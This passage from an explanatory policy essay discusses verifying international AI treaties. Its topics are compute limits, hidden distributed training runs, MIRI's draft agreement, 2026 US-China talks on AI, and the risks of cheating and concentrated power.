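A treaty with a fixed limit of 10^26 operations would become outdated for the same reason as the thresholds in American law. States would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would make violations harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of verification do.

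A state could hide a training run today by dividing it among 30 sites of about 1,000 chips each. Each site would look fairly ordinary from above. Training would be slower because the sites would have to exchange updates over long distances. If the chips no longer worked closely in step, a method for detecting synchronous training might also miss the run.

More sites also mean more people who could talk. If 300 people knew about the project and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. A government that watched its engineers closely and threatened their families might reduce each person's chance to 0.1 percent, and the chance of at least one report would fall to 26 percent. Whistleblowers are therefore a valuable addition to inspections, but they are least reliable where outsiders have the fewest other sources.

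### What the draft treaties would require

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of success at making AI systems do what people intend.

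Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At the rate in the earlier example, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the limit seems well suited to preventing the most dangerous runs. But the same chips would pass 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so an operator could carry out medium-sized runs without approval.

The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, because better algorithms would otherwise keep weakening the computing limits. This restriction is the hardest part to enforce, because a method that makes an existing chatbot cheaper to run may also make a more powerful model cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant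 skills.

Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions first. If those failed, members could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" development. That wording could cover sabotage and perhaps military force, which are serious penalties but also dangerous ones, particularly if the evidence of a breach is uncertain.

Other drafts set very different limits. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give numerical limits, and the thresholds for their outright bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The 10^26-operation run in the example would exceed the limit on total operations in two of them. The third would ban the run because it needs about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second, which is above that proposal's limit of 10^19. The fourth would require a licence for the run.

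Milder proposals would slow development without halting it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put global cooperation third, after embedded evaluators and coordination within the industry. To make an agreed pace enforceable, states would need to define it numerically. They could, for instance, let the computing limit for a training run double every year. But if algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective computing would grow sixfold. To keep that growth to a doubling, states would have to cut the limit by a third each year.

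A treaty that set a pace for AI development would need almost the same inspections as a ban, because inspectors would still have to check every large cluster. It would probably be easier to accept, since companies could keep selling better models. States might also tolerate a little more uncertainty about compliance, because a small violation would put the cheater a few months ahead, whereas under a ban it could leave the cheater as the only country with advanced AI.

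### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Any of these treaties would need the United States and China to take part, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to regular talks. The White House announced the talks as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, along with a channel for reporting incidents. China's version of the text calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both texts give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

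The incident channel could be useful without a treaty. An AI agent that broke into a foreign hospital's computers might look like a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The United States still has no such federal system.

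Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would advance their dialogue, whose aims included sharing good practice for testing advanced models, at the next meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's account that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

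VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military understanding. Without a text, nobody can say how much human involvement is enough or what counts as a "major military operation". Neither government has described a way to check compliance. The understanding may be a useful political signal, but it is not enforceable.

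Other decisions that month went in the opposite direction. Three days before the meeting, the US government tightened limits on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

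### Would states cheat?

No inspection system can guarantee that a rival isn't cheating. Supporters of a treaty reply that inspections only have to make cheating unlikely enough to succeed, and detect it early enough, that it isn't worth trying. This argument is reasonable when a state, like the companies in the assurance game, prefers mutual restraint to a race. But a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance might accept almost any sanction, so even a high chance of detection may not deter it.

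Open violation may be a bigger problem than secret violation. A country that already had 290,000 monitored chips could expel the inspectors and complete the 10^26 run in ten days. Other states would know immediately but have very little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning to a decade or more, but their draft omits this because it would also sacrifice most of the benefits of current AI.

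### Trade secrets and concentrated power

Soviet objections to visits by inspectors held up arms control during the Cold War, and the first agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and intelligence instead. AI developers have at least as much to protect as drug companies do, because a thief could copy a model that cost billions of dollars onto a small device and carry it away.

Power meters and cryptographic checks could reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets, since they reveal little about how a model works. But the methods that protect secrets best tend to be the least mature, while those available now put foreign inspectors close to the machines. Limiting inspections to the largest clusters would help for a few years, until dangerous training no longer needed a large cluster.

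Another objection is that a treaty would give a few governments enormous power. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the first members of a council that decided what everyone else could train. Officials could also use a register of AI researchers to monitor them for unrelated reasons. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Even if that is true, the council could still abuse its power, so other countries would have good reason to demand seats on it, a published record of its decisions and a right of appeal.

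### Would states wait?

The draft itself says that governments don't yet have the political will for it. It estimates that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. It therefore proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later. The Montreal Protocol developed similarly. In 1987 it required only a 50 percent cut in the main chemicals, and members agreed to a full phase-out as the evidence grew and substitutes improved.

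Gradual progress toward a treaty is riskier for AI, because algorithms improve each year and make hidden training easier. If a developer has already trained a dangerous model, a treaty would also have to control how people use it, which requires far more intrusive checks than limiting training does.

A register of large chip clusters seems the best place to start. Governments could begin one before they agreed on any limit, and it would be useful for a ban, an agreed pace of development or ordinary export controls. It would also be much easier to compile now, while a dangerous training run still needs tens of thousands of chips.
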